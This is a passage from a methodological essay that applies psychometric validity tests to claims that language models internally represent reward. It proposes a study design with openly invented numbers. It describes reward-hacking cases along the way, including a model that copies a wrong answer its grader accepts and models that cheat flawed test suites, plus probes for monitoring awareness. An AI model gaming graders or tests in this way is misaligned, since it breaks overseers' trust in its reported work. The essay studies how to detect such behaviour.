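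However, part of the case for the document-based measure is that reward-seeking should increase during reinforcement learning, and only that measure shows the increase. Choosing a measure because it gives the expected result makes it weaker evidence for that result. On Cronbach and Meehl's view, the disagreement between the measures might mean that one of them is poor, or that the expectation is wrong.

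An internal probe could help to decide, because it would share little with either measure. The document-based measure depends on persuasive writing and counts things like quotation marks, while a probe reads activations. If researchers built the probe from the original checkpoint, before any documents were involved, a flaw in the documents would be unlikely to produce the same pattern in the probe's results. Agreement between the probe and the document-based measure would therefore be strong evidence of convergent validity.

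The probe's reading should follow the belief that the experimenters implanted. A probe for predicted score should read higher after a comprehension than after a loop in the copy taught that its grader prefers comprehensions, and lower in the copy taught that its grader prefers loops. If the documents instead describe users and leadership as having opposite preferences, swapping those preferences should have little effect on the reading. A rise in both the reading and the behavioural gap during training wouldn't be enough on its own, since many unrelated things rise together over four checkpoints.

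The probe's reading might not grow across checkpoints. When asked directly, every o3 checkpoint could say which style the grader preferred, so the checkpoints seem to differ in how much they act on this knowledge. If so, the probe might respond equally well to the implanted belief in the early and late checkpoints, but ablating the probe's direction should reduce the behavioural gap more in the late one.

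Højmark and colleagues report no activation measurements of their own. They cite Anthropic's evidence of grader awareness in Claude, but agreement between findings from different models can't show that two methods measure the same thing. OpenAI hasn't released the o3 checkpoints, but gpt-oss-120b is open, so other researchers could apply both methods to it.

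## What the evidence in these cases lacks

The work on "value neurons" in language models borrows most directly from neuroscience. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a probe to predict from one layer's activations whether a model's answer would be correct (reward 1) or wrong (reward 0). After they removed the probe's least important inputs, about 1% of the layer's neurons predicted success roughly as well as the whole layer, even before the model began its answer. They call these value neurons. With a second probe, they found "dopamine neurons", which track how much each paragraph of a solution raises or lowers the model's chance of success.

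The value neurons predicted correct answers only modestly, with an average AUC of 0.67 across four models and two benchmarks. The AUC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen question the model gets right above one it gets wrong. Guessing gives 0.5, and ranking questions by length alone gives 0.62. But zeroing the value neurons in one layer of a model trained with reinforcement learning cut its accuracy on competition mathematics from 75.2% to 1.2%, while zeroing the same number of random neurons barely changed it.

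### The six cases side by side

The marks below grade the evidence that an internal state encodes reward (or the grader, in the last two rows) rather than the strongest rival. "Against" means that researchers made this comparison and the result favored the rival. Some of the researchers make a weaker claim, so a low mark isn't always a criticism of their work.

| Case | Construct claimed | Strongest rival | Convergent evidence | Discriminant evidence | Comparison with a model not trained on that reward | Causal use | Cases where reward and truth disagree | Reliability across seeds and datasets |
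|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the brain | Value of an action | Tendency to choose it | Some | Some | Some | Little | Not applicable | Some |
| Value neurons in language models | Expected reward | Question difficulty | Little | Little | Against | Little | None | Some |
| Human-feedback probes | Feedback learned in training | Sentiment or toxicity | Little | None | Little | Little | None | Little |
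| Maze vectors | How well the system is doing | Valence | Some | Little | Against | Some | None | Good |
| Grader awareness in Claude | Awareness of a grader | Attention to requirements | Some | Little | Some | Some | Little | Little |
| Implanted beliefs about graders | Reward-seeking | Coding tasks bring graders to mind | Against | Good | Good | Some | Good | Little |

The feedback probes got low marks for reliability because their predictions correlated significantly with the word ratings in only one of three models. The Claude measurements did too, because outsiders can't repeat them and Anthropic changed its methods between models. The belief experiments were marked down because nearly every rate came from one finetuned copy of the model.

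### One method, and no rivals

Most of the claims rest on a single method. Xu and colleagues found both kinds of neuron with similar probes, although they also had an approximation of each reasoning step's implicit reward. Choosing between candidate steps with the dopamine probe led to more correct answers than choosing with this approximation (72.3% against 63.5%, averaged over three models). But they don't report whether the two measures ranked the steps alike, which convergent validity requires.

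The second method for the feedback probes was GPT-4's descriptions of features, and both methods could have picked up sentiment. The rating for the belief experiments is "Against" because reward-seeking rose on the document-based measure but not on the prompt-based one.

Having two measures doesn't help much if they are nearly the same. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) describes a study of AI wellbeing in which researchers asked models which of two conversations had made them happier, and separately asked them to rate each conversation from 1 to 7. The two measures correlated 0.47 on average across 42 models. Both rely on the model's own reports of how it feels, so a habit of sounding cheerful about certain topics would affect both.

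Researchers also rarely measure rival variables alongside reward. Before a model begins its answer, its chance of success is almost the same thing as the question's difficulty, which question length measures poorly. Marks and colleagues had no separate measure of sentiment or toxicity to compare with their feedback probes. None of Anthropic's contrasting prompts for Claude described strict requirements without a grader.

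Han and colleagues ruled out confidence as an explanation for the maze vectors, but not valence or progress towards the current goal. Williams argues that their study and two similar ones don't adequately separate functional valence from preferences, value judgements or role-play. If Williams is right, even the more modest claim of "functional welfare" needs better discriminant evidence.

### Rewards that match something else

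In three of the cases, the reward was the same as some natural property: correctness for the value neurons, positive wording for the main feedback experiment, and reaching the goal in the maze. Claude's training included tasks where the model could score well with a grader without doing good work, but Anthropic reported no comparison between the model's internal states and its scores.

Comparisons with the starting model suggest that the value neurons mostly predate reward training. Xu and colleagues compared Qwen-2.5-7B with two versions that other developers had trained with reinforcement learning. At the strictest cut-off, the original model shared about 45% of its value neurons with each version, while the two versions shared about 38% with each other. The overlap expected by chance was 1%. The maze vectors also worked for steering in models that had never trained on the maze. Marks and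 colleagues compared too few features before and after training to establish a difference.

### Damage instead of changed choices

Zeroing value neurons shows that the network needs them, but the network would also need neurons that keep its reasoning coherent. Xu and colleagues tried to address this by showing that zeroing value neurons in another layer halved accuracy on competition mathematics but hardly affected the recall of facts. However, a factual answer takes only a few words, so the difference could be due to length. If the damage caused a fatal mistake at 0.5% of tokens, a ten-token answer would avoid one 95% of the time, but a 300-token solution only 22% of the time.

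A better test would change the forecast of success and see whether the model became more or less likely to check its answer or abandon its approach. Xu and colleagues leave steering for future work and describe their interventions as preliminary.

The ablation in the film-review experiment has the same weakness. Stimulating dopamine neurons created action-value signals in the brain, but this doesn't show that animals use those signals to choose actions.

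Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the maze case more carefully in *Same Outcome, Different Readout*. They built a text maze in which an unavoidable wind carried the model onto a tile worth 15 or −15 points. In half the episodes, a message announced the tile three steps ahead. They then found a direction that separated good outcomes from bad ones.

Adding this direction in Qwen3-4B changed 3.8% of moves, while random directions changed at most 1%. But a bad announcement changed about 41% of moves, and removing the direction barely reduced the difference between the model's responses to good and bad announcements. So steering along a direction can change a model's behavior even when the model hardly relies on that direction.

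Li and colleagues then trained the model on Han and colleagues' maze. Removing the direction at three layers reduced the difference between the responses by 19%, compared with 2% before training. The direction also became much better at predicting the points still to come, and its share of the variance that their regression could explain rose from 3% to 38%. This is the best evidence in any of the cases that reward training changes what an existing direction encodes, but it comes from one training run. A second run with smaller batches learned the maze less well and reached only 9%.

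The direction did worse on a test of discriminant validity. After the wind, the environment told the model exactly how many points it had gained or lost. A direction fitted to announced episodes kept only 24% to 55% of its above-chance accuracy in unannounced ones, depending on the model. A simple record of the reward received shouldn't depend on whether the model was warned.

### Checks that already exist

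To test whether a probe's accuracy is misleading, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019, in which every word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them, so if it does nearly as well on them as on the real task, its accuracy is weak evidence about the network. A control task would be worth running on the value-neuron probe, because that probe is a small neural network that could memorise a lot. But it wouldn't show whether the probe detects reward or correctness, because a probe can detect correctness without memorising labels.

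A newer framework, mechanistic validity, applies ideas from psychology and other fields to claims about networks. Its page on probing, *Case Study*, rates a claim based on probing alone as no more than "Proposed". Adding an intervention can raise the claim to "Causally suggestive", and adding control tasks and agreement between methods can raise it to "Mechanistically supported". The page also includes a multitrait-multimethod matrix for ordinary probing, with a question mark in every cell. Filling in that matrix would address the lack of second methods and measured rivals, provided that researchers chose rival concepts that are hard to distinguish from reward, since showing that a reward probe doesn't detect grammar would add very little support.

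Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, distinguish six levels of claim about a feature:

- Representation: a probe predicts the feature better than some stated predictor that doesn't use the activations.
- Accessibility: a stated type of probe predicts it to within a stated error.
- Identification: researchers recover the feature's own direction, apart from its sign and scale.
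- Functional substitution: replacing the activations with a reconstruction preserves the model's behaviour.
- Causal deployment: intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the claimed route.
- Mechanistic faithfulness: the explanation predicts the results of new interventions and situations that nobody used to develop it.

By this standard, value neurons reach the level of representation when the competing predictor is question length, but perhaps not when it is a good measure of difficulty. The levels would discourage researchers from treating a high AUC as evidence that the model uses a feature, but would do less to stop them from misnaming it. A correctness feature labelled "reward" could do well on most levels, and would fail on mechanistic faithfulness only if the new situations included outputs where correctness and reward differ.

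Causal language is another way to match claims to evidence. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish what correlates with what, what happens when researchers change something, and what would have happened in a particular case. They classified 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that readers could take roughly half of them as stronger than the evidence supports. They attribute this to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings.

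Their most useful point for reward is that if two properties always change together in the data, no method can tell which one a representation encodes without further assumptions. They use sentiment and topic as an example, but the point applies equally to reward and correctness. Of these proposals, this one most directly addresses rewards that match a natural property.

A much simpler check is to delete the text a probe may be relying on and measure how far its AUC falls. A forum audit did this with a probe meant to detect whether a model believed it was under observation. The probe had an AUC of 1.00, but a tag in the prompt indicated whether the user was on a free plan, and being on that plan implied monitoring. Deleting the tag reduced the AUC to 0.50, while deleting a random passage of the same length reduced it only to 0.88. This check would expose a reward probe that relied on a score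 or grading rule in the prompt, but not one that tracked correctness, because correctness doesn't depend on any single phrase that an experimenter could delete.

### Does the probe add anything?

A small reward-hacking experiment used GRPO to train a model with half a billion parameters on arithmetic. The grader also accepted one wrong answer, the number obtained by treating every minus sign as a plus. The prompt displayed that number as the result of an earlier attempt. Within about five training steps, the model stopped doing arithmetic and copied the number every time.

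A probe on the model's activations while it answered distinguished copied answers from honest ones with an AUC of 0.998. But a program that compared the answer with the number in the prompt was right every time, and the size of the answer alone gave an AUC of 0.98. Before the model started writing, when a warning would have been most useful, the probe's AUC was only 0.565. The experimenter then required several lines of working to try to produce a less obvious hack, but the model went back to solving the problems honestly.

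Psychologists use the term incremental validity for what a measure adds to the information already available. With linear prediction, the extra share of the variance in reward that a probe explains beyond a baseline is

(r_PR − r_BR · r_PB)² / (1 − r_PB²)

where r_PR is the correlation between probe and reward, r_BR is the correlation between baseline and reward, and r_PB is the correlation between probe and baseline. Suppose the probe correlates 0.30 with reward and the baseline 0.25, so the baseline alone explains about 6% of the variance. If the probe and baseline correlate 0.2 with each other, the probe explains a further 6.5%. If they correlate 0.8, it explains only a further 2.8%.

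Xu and colleagues scored value neurons and question length separately, and for the neurons they used whichever degree of pruning worked best. The gap between the neurons' AUC of 0.67 and question length's 0.62 therefore doesn't measure how much the neurons add to what question length already predicts. For the smallest of the four models, question length was the better predictor on both benchmarks.

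If a probe barely outperforms a baseline that uses only question length, its accuracy is poor evidence that it has found anything more than question length. This doesn't prove that the representation is absent. A network computes its activations from its input text, so a sufficiently elaborate analysis of that text could in principle match any probe, including one that had found the representation.

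### Useful whatever it measures?

Someone who runs a monitoring system could reasonably say that none of this matters, because a probe that predicts well is useful whatever it measures. The dopamine probe, for example, chose better reasoning steps than seven other methods, including asking the model whether each step was correct, and people can benefit from that without settling what the neurons encode. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) even defines understanding a network in practical terms, as using knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve other goals.

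The objection is right about predictive use. To justify a monitor, its developers have to show that it works on data like the data it will be used on, and that it improves on checks that need fewer resources. They don't have to show that it measures reward, but its success doesn't show that the model represents reward.

The difference matters when conditions change. If the model learns to exploit its grader, and correctness and reward then agree on only 70% of outputs, the correctness probe that predicted reward with 95% accuracy will predict it with only 70% accuracy. A true reward probe would continue to work. But the correctness probe would be the better monitor for a developer who wants to catch wrong answers, because the reward probe would give high scores to successful cheating. Joshi and colleagues similarly argue against judging methods only by their practical success, since success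 on a test is weak evidence about other situations unless it rules out alternative explanations that would fail there.

What a direction encodes also matters when people act on it or use it to draw conclusions about the model. If developers try to make a model less reward-seeking by removing a direction that actually encodes correctness, they may make the model less accurate without making it less reward-seeking. If someone used the maze direction to monitor a model's welfare, the reading after a loss of 15 points would depend on whether the model had predicted the loss.

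## A study design that could separate reward from its correlates

Most of these weaknesses have known remedies, and a single study could combine them. The study proposed here would test the claim that a model trained with reinforcement learning contains a prediction of the score that its training grader would give an output. Nobody has run this study, and its numbers are invented, except for results credited to named researchers or papers.

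Researchers would train copies of one model on different rewards and use several methods to measure both reward prediction and its closest alternative explanations. They would then test predictions that should fail if a feature only correlates with reward.

### Copies trained on different rewards

The training data would be a fixed set of solutions to arithmetic word problems. Grader 1 awards one point to a solution that states its answer before the working. Grader 2 awards one point to a solution with numbered steps. Neither checks whether the answer is right. The researchers would choose the solutions so that every combination of answer position, numbering and correctness is equally common, which makes the two rewards uncorrelated with each other and with correctness. They would train some copies of the model with each grader, show all the copies the same new solutions, and fit probes to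 predict both rewards from each copy's activations.

The copies train on saved solutions so that they differ only in the scores they receive. If each copy wrote its own solutions, the copies would soon be training on different text. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used saved responses in *Probe with Participation Trophies* to train two checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open language model, on identical text with identical rewards.

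Let A(i,j) be the AUC with which a probe on copy i predicts reward j. Suppose the results are as follows (invented numbers):

| | Predicting reward 1 | Predicting reward 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy trained on reward 1 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Copy trained on reward 2 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

The own-reward advantage measures how much training on a reward improves its prediction:

½[A(1,1) + A(2,2) − A(2,1) − A(1,2)] = ½[0.90 + 0.86 − 0.88 − 0.85] = 0.015

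A researcher who trained only the first copy would report an AUC of 0.90 and would not see that the second copy, which never trained on reward 1, predicts it almost as well. The second copy even predicts reward 1 better than it predicts its own reward.

The formula removes two nuisances. Some rewards are easier to predict than others, and some copies may have activations that are easier to read. If these effects add up, then

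A(i,j) = m + cᵢ + rⱼ, plus δ when i = j

where m is the overall level, cᵢ is the effect of the copy, rⱼ is the effect of the reward, and δ is what training on a reward contributes. Substituting this into the formula cancels everything except δ. The effects won't add up exactly when the AUC is close to 1, because there is then little room for improvement.

The two rewards must not be opposites. A probe fitted separately to each copy can predict the reverse of a reward by changing its sign, so the advantage would be 0 whatever the copies had learned. Reversing a reward is still a useful test, but only if the researchers fit the probe on one copy and apply it to another without refitting.

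Simple rewards like these also make a small advantage hard to interpret. A pretrained model probably already represents whether a solution has numbered steps, so training can't make this property much easier to decode. Grader 1 could instead reward numbered solutions that give the answer first and unnumbered ones that give it last. A linear probe can't compute this reward from separate representations of numbering and answer position, so it should do little better than chance on the base model unless the model already combines the two. Grader 2 could combine numbering with a third property, such as whether the solution states its units.

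### Why a positive advantage isn't enough

A large advantage would show that training on a reward makes that reward easier to read from the activations, but the copy might still not predict its score. Training makes the rewarded kind of solution more likely, so the copy may just have a sharper version of some feature that helps it write such solutions.

If rewarding correct answers strengthens formatting features, rewarding the formatting itself will probably strengthen them too. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) finds that training on mathematics mainly strengthens features for formatting, such as step breaks and markers before the answer. Steering those features in the base model recovered about 80% of the improvement from training. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) similarly reports few new features after reinforcement learning, and many more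 after supervised fine-tuning. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) found directions for three concepts separately in a base model, a copy that could cheat during training and a copy that couldn't. Each copy's directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with those of the base model.

To help interpret the advantage, one extra group of copies would learn to imitate the solutions that grader 1 accepted, without seeing the rejected ones. If the advantage is just as large in this group, a copy doesn't need to learn from differences in score to produce it. But the imitation copies may also change in other ways. In *RL's Razor* (2025), models scored 0.94 for similarity to their starting point after reinforcement learning but only 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning, on a scale where 1 means that two models represent text alike.

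Another group would receive random scores. Mao and colleagues prove that such scores carry no information about which answers are correct. But according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards still raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a standard mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for accurate rewards. The gains largely vanished on problems from a newer competition. One proposed explanation is that the model had already seen the benchmark, since it could reconstruct 54.6% of the problems from the first 60% of each. The proposed study should therefore use newly written problems and at least two families of base model.

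Jiang and colleagues came closest to a crossed-reward design with their 50 model copies, each of which preferred a particular word. But a copy that prefers "grapefruit" also tends to write it, and their comparison couldn't separate that tendency from a prediction of reward.

### Three quantities, three methods

The next step is a multitrait-multimethod matrix for reward prediction, correctness and valence. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, collected most of the data for a similar matrix. They trained models to program using a flawed test suite, then measured whether the models could judge correctness, predict what the tests would accept, and identify ways to cheat. They measured all three from the models' written reasoning, answers to direct questions, and activations.

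Beigi and colleagues report correlations only from the direct questions. Identifying ways to cheat correlated 0.58 with predicting acceptance and 0.28 with judging correctness. They conclude that these abilities are distinct, but without correlations between methods, nobody can tell how much of the 0.58 comes from the way they asked. They also used the models' answers to the direct questions to find the directions in the activations, so those two methods are not independent.

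In the proposed study, the new solutions would vary in three ways: whether the copy's own grader accepts them, whether they are correct, and whether the story in the problem is cheerful or grim. A problem in which 12 patients recover every day for a week requires the same multiplication as one in which 12 die every day. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) uses a similar contrast to check that a measure of valence doesn't just detect the topic, by counting how often the measure rises for good news and falls for bad news on matching prompts.

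The researchers would measure each quantity with

- a linear probe
- a feature from a sparse autoencoder, which they choose from its description before looking at any scores
- the copy's answers when they ask whether its training grader would accept the solution, whether the solution is right, and whether its story is pleasant.

All copies should share one autoencoder, because separately trained ones don't number their features in the same way. The researchers should also ask every question in both its original and reversed form. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) found that models often agreed both that they were introverted and that they were extraverted.

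Here is an invented matrix, in which R is reward prediction, C is correctness and V is valence. The numbers in brackets are reliabilities.

| | R probe | C probe | V probe | R feature | C feature | V feature | R answer | C answer | V answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R probe | (0.92) | | | | | | | | |
| C probe | 0.76 | (0.94) | | | | | | | |
| V probe | 0.40 | 0.39 | (0.90) | | | | | | |
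| R feature | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.25 | (0.88) | | | | | |
| C feature | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.65 | (0.90) | | | | |
| V feature | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.36 | (0.85) | | | |
| R answer | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.23 | (0.80) | | |
| C answer | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.57 | (0.84) | |
| V answer | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.30 | (0.76) |

The three measures of reward prediction correlate with each other at 0.60, 0.55 and 0.50, which is respectable evidence of convergent validity. Researchers who tested only convergent validity would probably claim success.

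The comparison with correctness is much less encouraging. The 0.60 and the 0.55 are each only 0.01 higher than the largest correlation in their row and column between measures that differ in both trait and method. The 0.50 is lower than the largest such correlation, the 0.51 between the reward feature and the copy's answers about correctness. Each of the three values is also lower than the correlation between reward and correctness within either of its two methods. For example, the 0.60 between the reward probe and the reward feature is below both the 0.76 between the two probes and the 0.65 between the two features. Reward does correlate more strongly with correctness than with valence whichever methods are used, so the pattern is at least consistent.

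The heterotrait-monotrait ratio gives the same verdict. Using only pairs that differ in method, the average correlation is 0.55 among the reward measures, 0.65 among the correctness measures, and 0.54 between the two sets:

0.54 / √(0.55 × 0.65) ≈ 0.90

The ordinary ratio for reward and correctness is 0.90, which fails the usual threshold of 0.85. The modified ratio from Roemer and colleagues, which uses geometric means, is also 0.90. The ordinary ratio for reward and valence is only 0.45, so these measures can distinguish reward from valence but not from correctness.

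The result would mean little if the researchers had used ordinary solutions. In the earlier example of 95% agreement, reward and correctness had a correlation of 0.90, so even a model with perfect, separate representations of the two would have a ratio of 0.90. With a balanced set of solutions, that model's ratio would be 0, so a high ratio is informative.

The probes need balanced training data too. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies a game in which a model should report a secret bit (a 0 or 1) truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true answer is also the required answer, so a probe fitted only on allies could learn to read either. In a Gemma model trained on reward, a truth probe fitted this way had an AUC of 0.006 on rivals. One fitted on both allies and rivals had an AUC of 1.000, although it also had twice as much data.

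A failed matrix wouldn't prove that the model has no separate reward prediction, because better measures might still separate reward from correctness. Rönkkö and Cho (2022), in *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity*, treat discriminant validity as a property of measures, not of the constructs they are meant to measure.

### Predictions that a correlated feature should fail

A nomological network for reward prediction should include risky predictions, ones that would probably turn out false if the signal represented something else. Correctness and the valence of the story are only two of the rivals. Training may also attach a sense of "good" to whatever the grader accepts, as it seems to have done in the maze, or the signal may reflect how likely the copy is to write a solution. The rivals predict different results:

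| Comparison | Predicted reward | Correctness | Learned valence | Writing habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer that the grader accepts, right answer that it rejects | Higher for the wrong answer | Higher for the right answer | Higher for the wrong answer | Higher for the wrong answer |
| Same solutions, in a copy trained on reversed scores | Reverses | Stays the same | Reverses | Reverses |
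| Accepted solutions worth 5 points and 1 point | Higher for 5 | No difference | Probably higher for 5 | Higher for 5 |
| Accepted solutions to a cheerful and a grim problem | No difference | No difference | Higher for the cheerful one | No difference |
| Accepted and rejected solutions that the copy is equally likely to write | Higher for the accepted one | No difference | Higher for the accepted one | No difference |

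The last three rows assume that both solutions are equally correct. No single comparison rules out every rival explanation, but together they do.

For the wrong-grader test, some copies of the model train on money problems with a faulty answer key that rounds every answer down to a whole dollar. If the right answer is $7.60, the grader accepts $7 and rejects $7.60. Other copies train with the correct key. On new problems, the signal should be higher after $7 in the copies that had the faulty key, and higher after $7.60 in the others.

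Beigi and colleagues ran the best existing version of this test. They sorted a fixed set of programs by whether they passed the flawed tests and a complete set of tests, then followed the models' assessments of those programs during training. But the flawed tests were merely incomplete, so they would almost always have accepted a correct program. Without correct programs that the grader rejected, it would have been hard to distinguish a prediction of acceptance from a signal that tracked whether a program looked like a trick. An answer key with rounded values would provide such cases, because it rejects some correct answers as well as accepting some wrong ones.

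Timing also matters, because the wrong-grader test can separate reward from correctness only once the model knows that the accepted answer is wrong. In their results, the model's reasoning early in training described 82% of the cheating programs as correct solutions. By step 200 this had fallen to 14%, and in 74% of cases the model acknowledged that the program was wrong. Researchers should therefore check that the model knows the answer is wrong before they use the test.

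The reversal test compares two copies of the model trained on the same solutions, one with the original scores and one with the 0s and 1s swapped. The researchers fit a probe on the first copy and apply it unchanged to the second. Suppose the probe's AUC for the original reward is 0.90 on the first copy. On the second, its AUC for that same reward should fall to about 0.10 if the probe detects predicted reward, and stay near 0.90 if it detects a property of the text. An AUC near 0.50 would be ambiguous, because the probe may have stopped working for an unrelated reason. Transferring a correctness probe in the same way would help show whether that had happened. Williams proposes a reward reversal for the maze-trained model too.

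Results can depend heavily on whether a probe is refitted. Jayabahu tested one Llama model with 14 versions of a prompt. Probes refitted to each version had AUCs between 0.080 and 1.000 on rivals, while a single unchanged probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. However, an unchanged probe's threshold can become unreliable after further training. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) applied a base model's probe to versions of the model trained with reinforcement learning. The probe still separated problems with derivable answers from the rest, with an AUC of at least 0.92 in ten runs, but the average reading for the underivable problems had moved above zero, the threshold for calling an answer derivable. Researchers should therefore report results from both refitted and unchanged probes, and compare how solutions rank instead of relying on the old threshold.

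Two studies are partial precedents for reversal. Jiang and colleagues trained ten copies of a model to avoid a word. The avoided word had the lowest reading on the value axis in 21.9% of trials before training and 27.3% afterwards, a small change in the expected direction. Beigi and colleagues switched a cheating model to accurate tests, and its rate of cheating fell from 40% to 3%. But when asked directly about cheating programs, the model was about as likely as before to answer that the flawed tests would accept them and to explain why. It presumably retained information about the old tests. A study should specify which grader its questions refer to, since a model can predict what one grader accepts while training with another.

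To test the effect of score size, the study would have the grader give 0, 1 or 5 points to different solutions to the same problem. Giving 5 points on some problems and 1 on others wouldn't work with GRPO, which usually divides the scores for each problem by their standard deviation. A group scoring 5, 0, 0 and 0 then has the same effect as one scoring 1, 0, 0 and 0.

The best way to rule out habit is to compare solutions that the copy is equally likely to write. If the KL penalty has a strength of 0.5, ideal training multiplies the probability of an accepted solution, worth 1 point, by e² ≈ 7.4 relative to a rejected one, worth nothing. An accepted solution therefore ends up as likely as a rejected one that started out 7.4 times more likely. Real training won't follow the formula exactly, so the researchers should match solutions by their measured probabilities after training.

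### Steering without damage

These comparisons could all succeed even if the copy never used the signal. To test whether it does, the researchers give a copy two solutions and ask it to submit one. They then double the difference between the two solutions' readings along the candidate direction. If the copy chooses by predicted score, it should submit the accepted solution more often. In a copy trained with the faulty key, that means submitting $7 more often, so steering towards reward would make its answers worse. When it has nothing to submit, the copy should still calculate exact answers as well as before.

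Beigi and colleagues included a similar check on competence. Removing their three directions together reduced cheating by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on programming problems without an evaluator fell only from 0.61 to 0.59. Removing a direction for success at programming reduced that accuracy to 0.44. The three-direction result is much better evidence than an ablation that simply breaks the model. But one of the three directions was for judging correctness, so the result doesn't isolate the prediction of acceptance. Removing the three directions also made ordinary failures more common.

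The direction that best predicts reward may not be the best one to steer along. In one of Jayabahu's Gemma models, steering along the more accurate truth direction moved the rate of truthful answers (when the bit was 1) only between 37% and 52%, while the less accurate direction moved it between 16% and 93%. Jayabahu notes that pushing the model the same way on every trial might only make it favour one answer. Doubling the difference between two solutions avoids this, because the push then depends on which solution has the higher reading.

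### Does psychometrics apply to networks?

Psychologists usually correlate scores across people, but it isn't obvious what corresponds to a person here. Sühr and colleagues ask whether a language model is one individual whose answers vary or a population from which each prompt draws a member. For this study, the right unit depends on the claim. A claim about what one copy represents requires correlations across solutions within that copy. A claim about what a reward teaches requires several copies, and a claim about language models in general requires several base models. Pooling all the data would confuse differences between copies with relationships within them. If one copy had higher readings on every measure, for instance, the measures would correlate in the pooled data even if they were unrelated within each copy.

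Researchers who train 100 copies of one Llama model have sampled only one base model, so the copies are more alike than a random sample of models would be. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* deals with a similar problem by resampling whole model families when it estimates uncertainty, because related models have similar scores.

The assumptions behind psychological tests may also not hold for networks. Before comparing groups, psychologists check for measurement invariance, meaning that a test relates to the attribute it measures in the same way in every group. Sühr and colleagues found that a standard personality questionnaire failed this requirement when they compared people with language models. The models' answers did not show the five separate traits found in people's answers.

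This is a strong objection to giving models human questionnaires. It matters less here because the researchers build their measures for the network and know the reward of every solution. Applying an unchanged probe to different copies of the network also directly tests a kind of invariance. Correlated errors are a bigger problem, since a probe and a sparse feature that read the same layer may share mistakes and seem to agree more than they should. The reversal and steering tests don't depend on those correlations.

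The network may also encode predicted reward in a way that a linear probe can't read. Shi and colleagues describe two features that are rarely active and share a single dimension. Any linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, but a simple nonlinear one can recover nearly all of it as the features become rarer. A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a representation is absent.

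Researchers could add a nonlinear probe, although a flexible enough probe might itself calculate the reward from numbering and answer position. The crossed design helps because such a probe could do the same calculation in every copy, so it would create no own-reward advantage. If a representation is spread over many directions, researchers can copy a whole layer's activations between runs instead of steering along one direction. They would then have to check more carefully that they hadn't also changed the copy's representation of correctness.

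Training dozens of copies is expensive but feasible for small models. In their saved-response experiment, Mao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model 64 times, updating only a small set of added weights. Developers are unlikely to train dozens of copies of a frontier model just for this purpose, but they could still test one on graders' known mistakes or, as Højmark and colleagues did, change its beliefs with contrasting documents. To save money, researchers should start with a few copies and the wrong-grader test, and can stop if the signal follows the truth.

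### Pre-registration and sample size

The study leaves many choices open, including the layer, probe type, sparse feature and steering strength. If researchers try enough combinations, something will look like reward. So they should make these choices on a separate set of problems, then publish the planned analysis before training the final copies.

In the plan, the researchers should name the quantity that each experiment estimates. Joshi and colleagues recommend also stating which interventions the claim covers and which explanations the evidence can't distinguish. For the crossed design, the quantity could be the average own-reward advantage across copies of one base model, and the researchers would state that a positive result can't distinguish reward prediction from writing habit. They should also state what they will conclude if the tests disagree. For example, if the signal passes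 the wrong-grader test but doesn't differ between equally likely solutions, they should call it a writing habit.

*The Proxy Presumption* (2026) recommends a "validity card" for reporting such evidence in a standard form. At a minimum, the card covers how stable a measure is and whether it adds anything beyond nuisance variables. For a reward probe, the nuisance variables should include correctness, valence, length and the copy's probability of writing the solution.

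The number of copies the study needs depends on how much they vary. In one experiment by Mao and colleagues, 16 runs with random rewards improved accuracy by an average of 4.5 percentage points. One run improved by 66.5 points, so the other 15 improved by only about 0.4 on average. A single run could therefore have given a very misleading estimate of the average effect.

The own-reward advantage is the average, across copies, of each copy's AUC for its own reward minus its AUC for the other reward. If this difference has a standard deviation of s among copies trained on the same reward, and each reward has n copies, the standard error of the advantage is s/√(2n). With s = 0.03, an invented value, about 17 copies per reward would give an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 0.015 at the 5% significance level. Three per reward would be enough for an advantage of 0.05. An advantage of 0.015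 is hardly worth 34 training runs, so researchers should decide in advance on the smallest advantage that would matter to them. They should also estimate s from a pilot.

Solutions to the same problem resemble each other, so they carry less information than the same number of independent solutions. If there are k solutions per problem and readings from the same problem have correlation ρ, the effective sample size is the total divided by 1 + (k − 1)ρ. With 200 problems, 10 solutions to each and ρ = 0.3, the 2,000 solutions are worth about 540 independent ones. Doubling the number of solutions per problem would raise this only to about 600, but doubling the number of problems would raise it to about 1,080. With 540 independent solutions, a correlation of 0.54 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.48 to 0.60, which is too wide to settle comparisons that depend on a difference of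 0.01.
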